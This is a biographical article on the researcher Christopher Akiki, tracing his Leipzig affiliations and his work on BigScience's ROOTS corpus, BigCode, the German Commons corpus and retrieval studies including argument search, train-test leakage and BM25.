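# Christopher Akiki: career at Leipzig University and work on open language data and bias

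## Career, affiliations and the public record

Christopher Akiki is a research scientist in Leipzig, Germany. He works on natural language processing, the part of computer science that deals with human language, and on information retrieval, the study of how to find and rank documents that answer a query. His published papers start in 2020, and nearly all have co-authors. Many of them examine who gathers the text that AI systems learn from, how outsiders can search it and how much developers disclose about it. He has also co-written studies of bias in image generators and of the market for downloadable AI models.

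Large language models are programs that learn from a very large collection of text, called a training corpus, to predict and so produce text. *The German Commons* (Gienapp, Schlatt and colleagues, 2025), which Akiki co-authored, describes a training corpus of 35.78 million German documents from 41 sources, including old newspapers and court decisions. The corpus contains about 154.56 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Nobody can read that much text, so people who want to know what a model has learned from have to search it, and this work draws on both of Akiki's fields.

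### The institutions

Leipzig University is a public university in Saxony, Germany, founded in 1409. Its computer scientists take part in two larger groups that appear repeatedly in Akiki's record, Webis and ScaDS.AI.

Webis' *Open Thesis Topics* describes the group as a "tightly cooperating research network" of computer science chairs (professors with their staff) at Groningen, Hannover, Jena, Kassel, Leipzig and Weimar. On its own page, Webis lists its fields as information retrieval, language processing, text mining and argumentation. A member can work at any of the six universities, so Webis membership alone does not identify a person's employer.

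ScaDS.AI is a permanent research centre for data science and AI, with sites in Dresden and Leipzig and strong ties to the main university in each city. According to TU Dresden's *ScaDS.AI Dresden/Leipzig*, it has more than 180 people and is one of five new centres that the federal government funds under its AI strategy. Saxony also helps fund it.

The company Hugging Face runs the Hub, an online platform that hosts AI models, datasets and demonstrations. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) traces the Hub's growth from a way of distributing two early language models in 2019 to the main global platform for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The Hub now holds more than two million models. Its users can also form "organisations", shared accounts for a project or group.

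BigScience was an open research collaboration that ran in 2021 and 2022 and produced BLOOM, a multilingual language model, and ROOTS, its training corpus. In *BigScience*, Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues (2022) trace the project to talks between Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and the two bodies that built and operate the French public supercomputer Jean Zay. Participants kept their posts elsewhere. The paper lists five home institutions for its seven authors and does not list BigScience as an employer for any of them.

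### From the first papers to 2026

Akiki's first two published papers date from 2020. He wrote *Exploring Argument Retrieval with Transformers* with the computer scientist Martin Potthast for CLEF, a European conference where research teams test search systems on common tasks. Webis' *Christopher Akiki*, his author record in a bibliography of retrieval research, lists that paper, one from 2021 and two from 2022, all four co-written with Potthast. The other 2020 paper, written for a workshop on computational humanities research, is not in that bibliography but is listed on his author page at the index csauthors.net, *Christopher Akiki*.

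Bibliographies like this list titles, venues and dates. They show that Akiki was publishing in 2020, but not where he worked or whether he was a student or a staff member at the time.

The BigScience case study of December 2022, with Akiki as first author, lists him at Leipzig University. Authors supply their own affiliations when they submit a paper, so this ties him to the university at roughly the date of publication, though not to a particular job or contract.

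A biography for the 2023 Mozilla Festival, an event about technology and society, describes Akiki as a research scientist at Leipzig University working on language processing, information retrieval and machine learning. It also lists a particular interest in data visualisation, a background in socio-cultural anthropology and involvement at the time in BigCode, an open collaboration that builds language models for program code. On his GitHub profile of September 2024, Akiki listed anthropology and network engineering under "Past Lives". Neither text gives a date or degree for these earlier fields, and because speakers usually write their own festival biographies, both accounts probably come from Akiki. The anthropology background is consistent with the BigScience case study, which opens with the historian of science Thomas Kuhn and the rise of very large research projects, but that paper has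 six other authors.

ScaDS.AI appears in later records of Akiki's affiliations. In February 2025 his Hugging Face profile listed an organisation called "ScaDS.AI German LLM" among his memberships, and in October 2025 the German Commons paper gave his affiliation as Leipzig University and ScaDS.AI. The centre works closely with the university, and a researcher can belong to both, so the longer affiliation is not evidence that he changed employer and may simply describe the same post more fully. It is uncertain when he acquired the ScaDS.AI affiliation, because authors do not always print every affiliation they hold.

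In November 2025 Akiki described himself on the social network Bluesky as a research scientist at ScaDS.AI Leipzig, a Hugging Face fellow and a member of the team at Lichess, a free chess website. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, from late 2025, lists him under ScaDS.AI Leipzig and the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer collective that audits the datasets behind AI models. Five of the paper's nine authors list the Initiative, all alongside another institution, so the affiliation seems to indicate membership of a shared project. The paper does not list Leipzig University among Akiki's affiliations, but the German Commons paper had done so only weeks before, so the omission is weak evidence that he had left.

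His Hugging Face profile remained active into the summer of 2026 but names no employer. The latest date for which a dated document shows him in a position is the end of 2025.

### Post and doctorate

None of these documents gives the year Akiki joined Leipzig University, a supervisor or a doctoral topic. He does not appear on two related public staff lists, as one would expect of someone employed in Leipzig. TU Dresden's list for ScaDS.AI gives office addresses in Dresden and omits the Leipzig site, while the list at Bauhaus-Universität Weimar gives years of service for past and present Webis assistants there.

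No record here calls Potthast Akiki's supervisor, though he is the obvious candidate for that role, or at least for a senior colleague. Besides the four early retrieval papers, he co-wrote the German Commons paper and two 2023 papers on search engines for training data. In the computer science bibliography dblp, Potthast's record also includes a 2023 conference paper with Akiki as fourth author and several Weimar assistants further down the list. Akiki's GitHub profile lists him as a member of Potthast's Temir group, whose page, *Intelligent Language Technologies*, places its work between language processing and information retrieval. These records document a long collaboration, but people also co-write papers with professors who do not supervise them.

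No doctoral thesis appears under Akiki's name. The csauthors.net index has a category for theses, but the entries it displays for him are conference papers and preprints (papers posted before or without formal publication). Such indexes cover theses unevenly, and this one stops at 2024. He may have a doctorate, be working on one, or never have started one.

His job title does not show whether he has a doctorate either. "Research scientist" may be a translation of *wissenschaftlicher Mitarbeiter*, the usual German grade, and TU Dresden's staff list includes people with and without doctorates under that title.

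Counts of his papers also need care. Csauthors.net lists at least 22 between 2020 and 2024. The retrieval bibliography has four, and so does the author page *Christopher Akiki* in the ACL Anthology, the main archive for language-processing research. The two sets of four do not overlap, because each archive collects its own field's conferences. Someone who consulted only one would take him for either a search specialist or a language-processing researcher. Automatic indexes can also overcount by merging people with the same name, but there is no obvious sign of that here, since the same co-authors and subjects recur. The figure of 22 is best treated as a minimum for those five years, and it excludes the German Commons paper and the study of model downloads, both from 2025.

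### Hugging Face and voluntary work

Akiki's papers suggest that he is not a Hugging Face employee, although the company appears throughout his record. The BigScience case study lists three of its seven authors under Hugging Face, and *Economies of Open Intelligence* lists four of its nine. Akiki is not among them in either paper, though he could have listed the company if he worked there.

Akiki has a set of community roles. In June 2026 his Hugging Face profile showed about forty organisations, including Hugging Face Fellows, BigScience, BigCode, Webis and BigLAM, an offshoot of BigScience for libraries, archives and museums. Some others belong to research projects, such as Stable Bias, a study of image generators. A few, with names like "Bohemian Matrices" and "Who find it first?", may be little more than experiments. Membership gives a user a place in a shared account. It is evidence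 of a connection, and sometimes of real work, but it does not show how much a person did or whether they were paid.

In April 2025, Hugging Face's activity log showed that Akiki's account had updated four Lichess datasets within the previous month. The largest held 513 million evaluations of chess positions, and another held 4.8 million chess puzzles. An earlier log shows that he had opened reminders on the Lichess pages to investigate a discrepancy between two file versions of the puzzle collection and to state the data type of each column. Errors of this kind can spoil an analysis that uses the data.

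He also publishes datasets under his own name, and by July 2026 his Hugging Face account had 37 public ones. They include solutions to programming exercises in many languages (about 79,000 rows) and Bible text (11.5 million rows). Several hold information about the Hub itself, including lists of its models, its organisations and the tokenizers (programs that cut text into tokens) used there. Another contains coordinates for plotting ROOTS, and on Bluesky he posts maps of large text collections in which each document is a dot. He made one such map, showing a million educational web pages, for a TED talk by the AI researcher Sasha Luccioni in October 2025.

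His part in giving datasets permanent identifiers is harder to measure. An older copy of his Hugging Face profile lists *Introducing DOI: the Digital Object Identifier to Datasets and Models*, dated 7 October 2022, among his articles. A DOI is a string of characters that uniquely identifies a digital object. The company's documentation, *Digital Object Identifier (DOI)*, compares it to a book's ISBN. According to the same page, the owner of a model or dataset can generate a DOI from the settings page, and its description includes the object's web address, version and creation date.

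Researchers had long had such identifiers for articles. According to *Digital Object Identifier (DOI)*, by the German science library TIB, the system dates from 1998, and DataCite, a non-profit association that issues DOIs for research data, followed in 2009. Datasets on the Hub can change after publication, as Akiki's Lichess updates show. If a paper cites a dataset only by name, readers may not know which version it used, and a DOI with version information reduces that doubt. The profile identifies Akiki as an author of the 2022 article but does not show which parts he wrote or whether he helped build the feature.

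Akiki took part in the upkeep of BigScience's models, which went on long after the collaboration had closed. When a user asked for a DOI for one of the smaller versions of BLOOM, the log shows activity from his account in the thread about two days later. In 2024 Hugging Face recorded him, under an earlier username, in discussions on BLOOM's page about its tokenizer, an error message and an installation that had run out of disk space. In June 2026, nearly four years after BLOOM's release, his account was still active in similar threads, including one from a user asking why a BigScience model had 1.3 billion parameters when a similarly named one had 780 million.

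## BigScience and the making of open training data

BigScience began with a request for computer time on Jean Zay, a supercomputer with nearly 2,700 GPUs. Its founders wanted to train a language model with about 100 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). Private companies were training most models of that size, with no oversight from the wider research community or from the people the models might harm. The founders' grant application emphasised openness, inclusion and responsibility. The project launched in May 2021, held its last workshop a year later, and released its model, BLOOM, in July 2022.

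### How the collaboration worked

Akiki and colleagues write that BigScience grew from ten proposed working groups to 30 as people joined. The groups' subjects included model design, engineering, evaluation, data, law and ethics. Each group had chairs who organised its work, and participants could join several groups or start new ones.

The groups made decisions by consensus. Before going ahead, they tried to settle the concerns of everyone who had relevant expertise or was directly affected. Written discussion came first, so that people on different continents could take part, although live meetings worked better for subtle points. This process was slow, and because of the supercomputer's schedule, participants had to do much of the work of setting data governance rules, choosing sources and cleaning the text at the same time. Ideally, they would have finished each step before starting the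 next.

An ethical charter set out the values participants committed to, including inclusivity, diversity, openness, reproducibility and responsibility. Its drafters started from value pluralism, the view that people can rank values differently without any of them counting as less important, and combined it with the Confucian principle of harmony. They distinguished intrinsic values, which they meant to be permanent, from extrinsic values, which serve the intrinsic ones and can change. Interdisciplinarity, for example, was an extrinsic value that served inclusivity. Engagement was low until there was a first draft. Participants adopted the final version through a questionnaire, which reached people with no time for ethical debate but left less room for nuance.

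### The argument about data

Akiki and his co-authors reject the popular belief that data are a neutral picture of the world. They start from the digital divide, in which some people have much less access to the internet and similar technology than others. Those people leave fewer digital traces, so any collection of online text under-represents them. A language model trained on such a collection can reinforce or even amplify its inequalities.

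Companies still have an incentive to use this text because so much of it is easy to get from the web. The paper borrows the philosopher Ulrich Krohs's term "convenience experimentation" for research that uses a method or dataset because it is at hand, whether or not it suits the problem.

Their remedy is to involve more people early. They contrast this with a "train first, ask questions later" approach, in which ethics and governance become damage control. BigScience therefore contacted grassroots groups, national libraries and universities while its goals were still open, and it looked for working-group chairs from varied backgrounds. The authors also wanted to avoid "helicopter research", in which a few institutions build resources for a community's language but keep the direction and ownership to themselves. At BigScience's data events, participants could catalogue resources useful to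 their own work, even if BigScience had no use for them.

The claim that web data leave people out is easier to support than the claim that participation solves the problem. Testing the second claim directly would require another model, built with the same computing power but without the participants, and nobody built one. The composition of ROOTS offers some indirect evidence.

### From sources to ROOTS

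According to *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022), the data teams first chose eight of the world's most widely spoken languages. On the advice of language communities, they then expanded the selection from Swahili to the Niger-Congo languages, and from Hindi and Urdu to the Indic languages. Any three fluent speakers could add another language if they agreed to select its sources and guide the processing.

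Participants then catalogued 252 sources at events run with groups such as Masakhane, which works on African languages. They also suggested websites, whose pages the team retrieved from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The team took program code from GitHub but, because of a software bug, kept only code under the GPL, a "copyleft" licence that requires anyone who distributes a modified version to do so on the same terms.

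According to *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023), participants selected and documented 62% of the corpus, and the other 38% came from OSCAR, a ready-made collection of Common Crawl text. The team used OSCAR because earlier models had relied on similar data, so leaving it out would have made comparisons difficult, and because the project would otherwise have been about a third short of the text it needed. OSCAR was therefore partly a convenient source of the kind that Akiki and his co-authors warn about. The team acknowledged that using it was in tension with their values of consent and privacy, since it is nearly impossible to identify everyone who wrote the text in a web crawl.

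Participants' contribution is clearer in the cleaning, which aimed to keep text "written by humans for humans" and remove spam, page code and repetition. Fluent speakers set the filter thresholds for each language, and the share of OSCAR documents removed ranged from 5.2% in Basque to 48.8% in Bengali. In an earlier corpus, a list of banned words meant to catch pornography had also removed LGBTQ+ text and African American English. BigScience told its list-makers to include only words always used in a sexual context, and to leave out insults and all words about race or sexual orientation.

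The team then removed near-duplicates and used simple pattern-matching to mask email addresses, phone numbers and similar details in the OSCAR text. Volunteers had developed a more sophisticated privacy tool, but the team did not have time to run it on so much text.

Participation did much more to add languages to the corpus than to balance the amount of text in each, which remained very uneven. English made up 30% of the finished corpus, Simplified Chinese 16% and French 13%. Of the 46 natural languages, 22 were from sub-Saharan Africa, but together they amounted to about 0.4 gigabytes, compared with 485 gigabytes of English.

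### BLOOM and the limits on sharing its data

The team trained BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, on Jean Zay for three and a half months. Its results partly reflect the imbalance in ROOTS. Le Scao and colleagues scored its translations by their overlap with human translations. BLOOM scored 45.6 from French to English and 37.4 from Swahili to English, but only 1.3 from Swahili to Yoruba, even though both languages were in the training corpus.

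In HELM, an outside benchmark of many language models, BLOOM was roughly as accurate as the previous generation of English-only models and less accurate than newer ones. It was among the best models for fairness, average for bias and slightly more toxic than average. The BLOOM paper reproduces these results and points out that the tests were only in English, which is a reasonable reply for a multilingual model. The BLOOM team also tested the model for stereotypes in English and French and found little overall bias, but warned that the test had known weaknesses and covered few situations. These results don't show whether wide participation made the model fairer.

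BigScience also planned an international body in which data providers, rights-holders and hosts would agree on how others could use the data, but did not manage to set it up before training began. Instead, the team asked some providers, including the newspaper *Le Monde*, for explicit permission, and kept sources separate for as long as possible so that it could treat each one according to its own terms. Licences, privacy risks and agreements with the original holders limited distribution to 223 of the 498 component datasets. Researchers who wanted to study the rest had to apply to join the project's own analysis work.

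### Akiki's part

Akiki is fourth in the author list of the ROOTS paper and one of five people marked as equal first contributors. In the paper's statement of contributions, Laurençon and colleagues credit him with adding more than a hundred datasets to the crowdsourced part of the corpus. Only Albert Villanova del Moral added more, and several contributors added just one or two. Akiki also wrote scripts for loading datasets, worked on cleaning, filtering and visualisation, advised on analysis and helped write the paper.

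Akiki appears third among BLOOM's "Major Contributors", but the order means little because the team shuffled the list randomly after the first name. Being in the group matters more, since it was for people without whom BLOOM "would not have happened", or who spent over 20% of their time on BigScience. The paper also lists him under dataset, broader impacts, applications and organisation, but not under architecture, engineering or tokenization, so his main work seems to have been on the data and on running the project.

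### Participation and the closing survey

Over 1,200 people registered for BigScience. Akiki and colleagues could trace direct contributions to the released work for 365 of them, about 30%. They mapped 308 of these contributors to 38 countries of residence, and the largest group lived in the US. The African countries they name are Kenya, Nigeria and Ghana. The ROOTS paper gives a figure of 60 countries, which probably covers everyone who signed up.

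Only 24 people answered the survey at the end of the project, 2% of those who had registered. Even if all 24 were among the traced contributors, the response rate in that group was under 7%. Almost 70% of respondents, about 16 or 17 people, said they would join a follow-up project, and nobody said they would not. If the 24 had been a random sample, the true share could plausibly have been anywhere from just under half to about four-fifths.

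The survey respondents were not a random sample, however. People who had enjoyed the project were probably more likely to reply than those who had drifted away. The people reporting the results had also helped to run BigScience. The survey therefore cannot show how most participants felt, or whether speakers of smaller languages had real influence over decisions. It is more useful as a source of specific complaints, since a problem can be real even if only a few people mention it.

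The survey answers may also not fully reflect the work on ROOTS. German ranks second, after English, among the languages in the survey results, but it is not one of the corpus's 46 languages.

Respondents rated communication within their own groups highly and communication between groups much lower. Some disliked the dominance of English. Some latecomers found it hard to orient themselves because there were so many groups and channels. Respondents also asked for more steering and funding.

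The paper also criticises BigScience's informal structure. BigScience never became a legal entity, so it could not pay contributors or cover costs such as licence fees. Most respondents had volunteered without explicit pay, and the project depended on their motivation and free time. A formal organisation would have taken too long to set up, and people employed in industry would have needed their managers' approval to join, but the informal arrangement made it harder for companies with cautious legal departments to take part.

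Consensus also made deadlines harder to meet. As they approached, Hugging Face often solved the problem by assigning its own staff and resources, and two of its employees served as programme managers, one of them full-time. The authors doubt that the project would have achieved as much without this help. This qualifies the case for BigScience as an alternative to company-led research, since the volunteers still needed a company to keep the work on schedule.

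### BigCode and the wishes of code owners

Akiki also joined BigCode, a collaboration on program code. Harm de Vries of the software company ServiceNow, inspired by BigScience, proposed the project to Thomas Wolf. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023) describes a firmer structure than that of BigScience. ServiceNow and Hugging Face signed a research agreement and supplied the computers and staff time equal to six full-time employees. A steering committee could make the final decision if a working group failed to agree. BigCode was also more selective, requiring applicants to have a professional research background. By May 2023 it had 675 participants, about a third of them in the US.

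Its first model appeared in December 2022. The project's technical report, *SantaCoder* (2023), describes a model with 1.1 billion parameters that outperformed an open model six times its size. Surprisingly, the model became significantly worse when the team trained it only on repositories (project folders) with five or more GitHub stars, a common sign of popularity. Stars were an easy measure of quality but a poor way to choose training data.

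StarCoder, with 15.5 billion parameters, followed in May 2023. Li, Ben Allal and colleagues (2023) found in *StarCoder* that the model matched or beat an early OpenAI coding model. Its base version also ranked above BLOOM on a set of English reasoning tasks, with less than a tenth of the parameters. BLOOM had quickly become outdated, and StarCoder has since become outdated too.

Akiki is the eighth of 67 authors on the StarCoder paper, which lists him under both Leipzig University and ScaDS.AI, so he was affiliated with ScaDS.AI by 2023. His Hugging Face profile also lists the papers on SantaCoder and StarCoder2, the 2024 successor to StarCoder. The governance card does not name him as an author or as a member of the steering committee or core team, so there is no evidence that he designed BigCode's rules on consent.

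The first of those rules concerned licences. The training corpus, The Stack, contained 6.4 terabytes of code under permissive licences, which allow almost any reuse. Because of its bug, the only code in ROOTS had been copyleft. Hughes and colleagues write that they excluded licences with an attribution clause because a language model cannot reliably credit the programmers whose code it learned from. They also tell users of The Stack to respect such clauses where they apply, which suggests that the exclusion was incomplete.

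Many programmers had chosen their licences before language models for code existed, so a licence was weak evidence of whether they wanted their code used for training. BigCode therefore let developers opt out. They could look up their GitHub username in a tool called "Am I in The Stack" and request that their code be removed, and the team left it out of later versions of the dataset. By the time the team prepared StarCoder's training data, 44 people had opted out.

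That number may leave out developers who objected, because they had to hear about the tool and had only a few months to respond before training. BigCode members also consulted 50 people through interviews and workshops, and most were neutral or positive about the use of their code. None of the interviewees wanted to opt out. But most participants came from North America and Europe, and some belonged to organisations already involved in open research, so they were unlikely to represent programmers in general.

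Some of the people who opted out said that code should be used only if its developers opt in, or that using their code without payment was unfair. Others worried about legal liability or personal information, or thought their code was too poor to learn from.

The opt-out also had technical limits. It applied to individual repositories, so copies of the same code elsewhere could remain in the corpus. Users had downloaded The Stack about 50,000 times by May 2023. Its terms required them to switch to updated versions, but BigCode had no obvious way to check whether they did. BigCode also could not reliably remove specific information from a model after training.

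For that reason, the team tried to remove personal data beforehand. It paid 1,399 online workers a total of $39,000, an average of about $28 each, to mark names, passwords and other private details in 12,000 code samples. It then trained a detection program on the results and masked what it found. Li and colleagues caution that some personal information may remain. They also released search tools so that users could check whether StarCoder's output copied its training data.

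### An openly licensed German corpus

*The German Commons* applies a stricter rule, requiring every document to have an explicit open licence. It also covers German, a major language that ROOTS left out. Gienapp, Akiki and their colleagues criticise web corpora for unclear licensing, including ROOTS, which Akiki had worked on. They also describe these corpora as derived "almost exclusively" from Common Crawl. This is unfair to ROOTS, which took 38% of its text from OSCAR and only a few per cent more from archived copies of the suggested websites. Their point about licences is sound, however, because BigScience could not redistribute more than half of its component datasets.

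The team began with the German part of Common Corpus, a collection from the French company PleIAs. Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about AI, wrote that the whole collection had about two trillion tokens and appeared to be the largest of its kind. Stricter rules on licences and quality reduced the German text from 112 billion tokens to 70 billion, and the team then added newer and previously unused sources.

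The corpus includes public-domain text and text under attribution-only or copyleft licences, but excludes text whose licence bars commercial use. About three-quarters of the tokens are in the public domain. The paper's licence figures add up to about 169 billion tokens, not the stated total of 154.56 billion, so they may describe an earlier version of the corpus.

The processing had several steps:

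- The team extracted plain text and repaired errors from scanning, such as words broken across lines.
- A language classifier removed documents that it did not rate as at least 65% likely to be German, and the team also discarded texts shorter than 32 tokens.
- Quality filters removed documents with unusual word lengths, heavy repetition or signs of bad scanning.
- The team deleted near-duplicate paragraphs, replaced personal details such as email addresses with generic text, and checked each licence against its list.

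About half of the original material remained. The language, length and quality filters removed 46%, mostly foreign-language text from multilingual sources and very short documents. Removing duplicates cut another 2.7%. The final checks on licences and personal data removed less than 0.1%, unsurprisingly, since the team had chosen its sources for their licences.

The weak point is how the team established those licences. The researchers relied on information from the providers without checking it further, according to The Decoder's news report on the release, *German Commons shows that big AI datasets don’t have to live in copyright limbo*. Gienapp and his co-authors accept that some labels may be wrong, but argue that the risk is tolerable because they used established institutions such as national libraries, courts and universities. That argument is less convincing for the YouTube transcripts,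 which make up about 9% of the tokens, because individual uploaders select the licence and may not own the material.

Open licences make the German corpus easier to share, but they also introduce bias. Copyright expires, so much of the text that anyone may freely use is old. News and cultural works make up 82% of the corpus, and one of its main newspaper collections runs from 1671 to 1994. Scientific text accounts for only 0.54%. The authors warn of a "nostalgia bias", scanning errors in old print and too little Swiss, Austrian and Low German.

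The German Commons is also limited by its size. Hartel and Dürr, writing for the German AI company Aleph Alpha, estimate that training their models takes at least four trillion German tokens. They note that developers can repeat the same text about four times before the benefit fades. Even repeated four times, the German Commons would supply only about 15% of those four trillion tokens.

More openly licensed text is available in English. *The Common Pile*, an eight-terabyte collection of openly licensed and public-domain text, is large enough to train models without other data. *The Common Pile v0.1* reports that two models trained on it, with seven billion parameters each, performed competitively. Developers who want a German model of the size that Aleph Alpha describes still need web text, translations or other data with less certain rights.

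## Retrieval experiments and search engines for training data

In his first two retrieval papers, Akiki tried to build better search engines for arguments. In the next two, he and his co-authors looked for faults in the data used to train and test search engines. He then helped apply retrieval methods to the training corpora of language models.

### Searching for arguments

The 2020 and 2021 papers describe entries to Touché, a competition at the CLEF conference. Given a controversial question, such as whether humans are the main cause of climate change, a system had to find relevant arguments among about 388,000 from online debate sites. According to *Overview of Touché 2020* (Bondarenko, Fröbe and colleagues, 2020), the organisers paid online workers to grade each system's top results for relevance. They then scored the systems with a measure called nDCG@5, which adds up the grades of the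 first five results, with less weight for lower positions, and divides the sum by that of the best possible ranking, so a perfect ranking scores 1.

The baseline, DirichletLM, ranks a document by how likely its mix of words is to produce the query. It does not measure whether the text is a good argument.

In 2020, Akiki and Potthast tried to improve on this with language models. In one version, the early text generator GPT-2 continued the question with argumentative sentences, and the system searched for those as well. In another, the model BERT suggested single words to add to the query. A third version replaced word matching with a model that converted the question and every argument into lists of numbers representing their meaning, and the system returned the arguments closest to the question.

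| Entry | Method | nDCG@5 | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, collection version 1 | Extra words from BERT | 0.743 | 0.769 |
| 2020, collection version 2 | Extra sentences from GPT-2 | 0.808 | 0.756 |
| 2020, collection version 2 | Extra words from BERT | 0.755 | 0.756 |
| 2020, collection version 2 | Closeness in meaning (three runs) | 0.519 to 0.598 | 0.756 |
| 2021 | LambdaMART with 4 signals | 0.678 | 0.626 |
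| 2021 | LambdaMART with 9 signals | 0.647 | 0.626 |
| 2021 | Baseline method with poor arguments removed | 0.626 | 0.626 |
| 2021 | Extra words from RoBERTa | 0.577 | 0.626 |
| 2021 | Question-answering model | 0.557 | 0.626 |

The GPT-2 run had the highest score on version 2 of the collection, but only three teams have scores for that version. On version 1, where most teams competed, the pair's only scored run fell below the baseline. Bondarenko and colleagues found that few entries beat the simple baselines, and those that did were only slightly better.

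For the next year's entry, described in *Learning to Rank Arguments with Feature Selection* (2021), Akiki, Fröbe and colleagues first cleaned the collection. They sorted the arguments into 100 clusters, labelled the clusters by hand and dropped the useless ones, such as lists of YouTube links or repeated phrases like "I agree." This did not change the relevance score.

Their best runs used LambdaMART, which learns from human judgements how to combine several signals, such as word-match scores and the length of a discussion. The version with four signals did better than the one with nine. The team thought the larger version had overfitted, or learned accidental patterns in its training data, because it had only 996 judgements to learn from. Even the best run's gain over the baseline is uncertain, because the 95% confidence intervals overlap considerably (0.607 to 0.746 for the best run, 0.550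 to 0.691 for the baseline).

The language models did worse than the baseline in 2021, probably because nobody had trained them on arguments. The winning team scored 0.720 with its own well-tuned version of DirichletLM, a word-matching method. The 2020 data later became part of BEIR, a benchmark for neural search models, and Thakur, Bonifacio and colleagues (2024) re-evaluated such models on that data.

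### Test questions that resemble training questions

Researchers test a search system on new questions to find out how well it will work in general. If a test question closely resembles a training question, the system may do well just by repeating what it learned for the training question, and its score then overstates how well it handles unfamiliar questions. Researchers call this train-test leakage.

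Researchers often train neural search models on MS MARCO, a dataset with 367,013 queries, and sometimes on ORCAS, which adds about ten million. They then test the models on much smaller sets, such as Robust04, which has 250 questions about news articles. In *How Train-Test Leakage Affects Zero-shot Retrieval* (2022), Fröbe, Akiki and colleagues used a language model to find training queries similar in meaning to the test questions, and checked the closest matches by hand. They found near-duplicates for 172 of the Robust04 questions (69%), and for 74% and 76% of the questions in two newer test sets, the Common Core tracks of 2017 and 2018.

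Most of this overlap comes from ORCAS. In MS MARCO alone, which the standard versions of these models use, only 53 Robust04 questions (21%) had a likely match.

To measure the effect of leakage, the team trained five models on sets of 500 to 64,000 queries. Some sets had no leakage, some included a fixed number of near-duplicates of test questions, and some included the test questions themselves, as an upper limit. The team repeated each training run five times and scored the first ten results with nDCG@10.

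The effects were mostly small. The strongest model, monoT5, scored 0.461 on Robust04 without leakage and 0.457 with near-duplicates. On the 2018 set, its score rose from 0.417 to 0.448, but the increase was not statistically significant. Five of the 15 comparisons between training with and without near-duplicates were significant. Three were gains, all for KNRM, the weakest model, and two were losses. The paper suggests that near-duplicates helped less on Robust04 because its articles are from 1989 to 1996, while the MS MARCO pages are from 2018.

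Leakage could still change which model came out ahead. Without it, KNRM scored below another model, Duet, on Robust04 (0.194 against 0.201). With near-duplicates in its training data, KNRM scored 0.214, which would have beaten Duet trained without them. The authors therefore advise researchers to avoid leakage, although they call their overall results reassuring. Real training data also contain far less leakage than the experiments used. Even in the largest Robust04 training set, near-duplicates made up 0.8% of queries, compared with roughly 0.04% in MS MARCO and ORCAS.

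### Labels that no longer fit the page

The other 2022 paper deals with outdated labels. The creators of MS MARCO had people mark passages as relevant to a query, and later transferred each label to the page they found at the same web address. They collected the pages in 2018 for Version 1 and again in 2021 for Version 2. In the meantime, some pages had changed, including one that had given the magnesium content of kidney beans and had become a general magnesium shopping list.

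Models trained on Version 2 did worse than those trained on Version 1, although Version 2 was supposed to be an improvement. In *Noise-Reduction for Automatically Transferred Relevance Judgments*, Fröbe, Akiki and colleagues (2022) investigated whether changed pages were the cause. They used monoT5 to estimate the relevance of both versions of 325,183 labelled pages, then manually reviewed samples where the estimates differed sharply. From these they estimated that Version 2 had about 13,100 wrong labels (4%) and Version 1 just under 4,000 (1%). The true number for Version 2 may be higher, because in a random sample of 100 pages, nine were relevant in Version 1 but not in Version 2, and none were relevant only in Version 2.

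Wrong labels could make retrieval much worse. The team selected pages whose Version 2 copy looked irrelevant and trained monoT5 on either the Version 1 or the Version 2 copies. On one test, nDCG@10 was 0.562 with the Version 1 copies and 0.142 with the Version 2 copies, a fall of 75%. This is a worst case, because the team chose pages likely to have errors. With randomly chosen training queries, the score was 0.570 with the better copy of each page and 0.531 with the worse one.

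Outdated labels probably explain only part of the problem with Version 2. In another set of pages, the reviewers found errors in only 4 of 100, yet Version 1 still led to a much better score than Version 2 (0.597 against 0.472). The paper lists other possible causes, including differences in how the two versions' text was prepared.

### How BM25 works

In both 2022 studies, the neural models only reordered the top 100 results of an older formula, BM25. It is the standard word-matching method for ranking documents, and Akiki and his colleagues later used it to search ROOTS. A common version scores document *D* for query *Q* as follows:

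$$\text{score}(D,Q)=\sum_{q\in Q}\text{IDF}(q)\cdot\frac{f(q,D)\,(k_1+1)}{f(q,D)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|D|}{L}\right)}$$

$$\text{IDF}(q)=\ln\left(1+\frac{N-n(q)+0.5}{n(q)+0.5}\right)$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- *q* is a word in the query, and *f(q,D)* is the number of times it occurs in the document.
- |*D*| is the document's length in words, and *L* is the average length in the collection.
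- *N* is the number of documents in the collection, and *n(q)* is the number that contain *q*. IDF, or inverse document frequency, is therefore higher for rarer words.
- *k*₁ controls how quickly further repetitions of a word stop adding to the score.
- *b*, between 0 and 1, controls how much the formula penalises long documents.

Suppose a collection has two documents and someone searches for "Hamlet soliloquy". Document A has 50 words and contains each search word once. Document B has 150 words and contains "Hamlet" five times but never "soliloquy". The average length is 100 words, and common settings are *k*₁ = 1.2 and *b* = 0.75.

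"Hamlet" occurs in both documents, so its IDF is ln(1.2), or about 0.18. "Soliloquy" occurs in only one, so its IDF is ln(2), or about 0.69. For document A, the fraction is 2.2 / (1 + 0.75) ≈ 1.26 for both words, and the score is 0.18 × 1.26 + 0.69 × 1.26 ≈ 1.10. For document B, the fraction for "Hamlet" is 11 / (5 + 1.65) ≈ 1.65, and the score is 0.18 × 1.65 ≈ 0.30.

Document A ranks first because it contains the rarer word. The five mentions of "Hamlet" in document B add only slightly more to its score than the single mention adds to A's. BM25 does not match synonyms, so a page about "the prince's famous speech" would score zero.

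### The ROOTS Search Tool

In *The ROOTS Search Tool* (2023), Piktus, Akiki and colleagues applied this method to the entire corpus used to train BLOOM. A search engine for C4, another training corpus, already existed, but its makers had not documented how it worked. The ROOTS team described its tool as the largest of its kind at the time.

For ordinary searches, the team cut the documents into snippets of at most 128 words. This made the texts similar in length and so easier to compare. It also kept users from reconstructing the corpus, much of which BigScience had no right to redistribute. Each result has an identifier that links it to its dataset and document.

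The team built 13 BM25 indices, which are lookup tables of the words in each snippet. Ten cover single languages, two cover the Indic and Niger-Congo language groups, and one covers program code. Together they hold about 2.17 billion snippets and take up 2.5 terabytes, more than the corpus itself. The team used language-specific software to split text and simplify words in English, French and several other languages, but split text only at spaces in Vietnamese, Basque, and the Indic and Niger-Congo languages. Searches in that second group are probably more likely to miss other forms of the same word.

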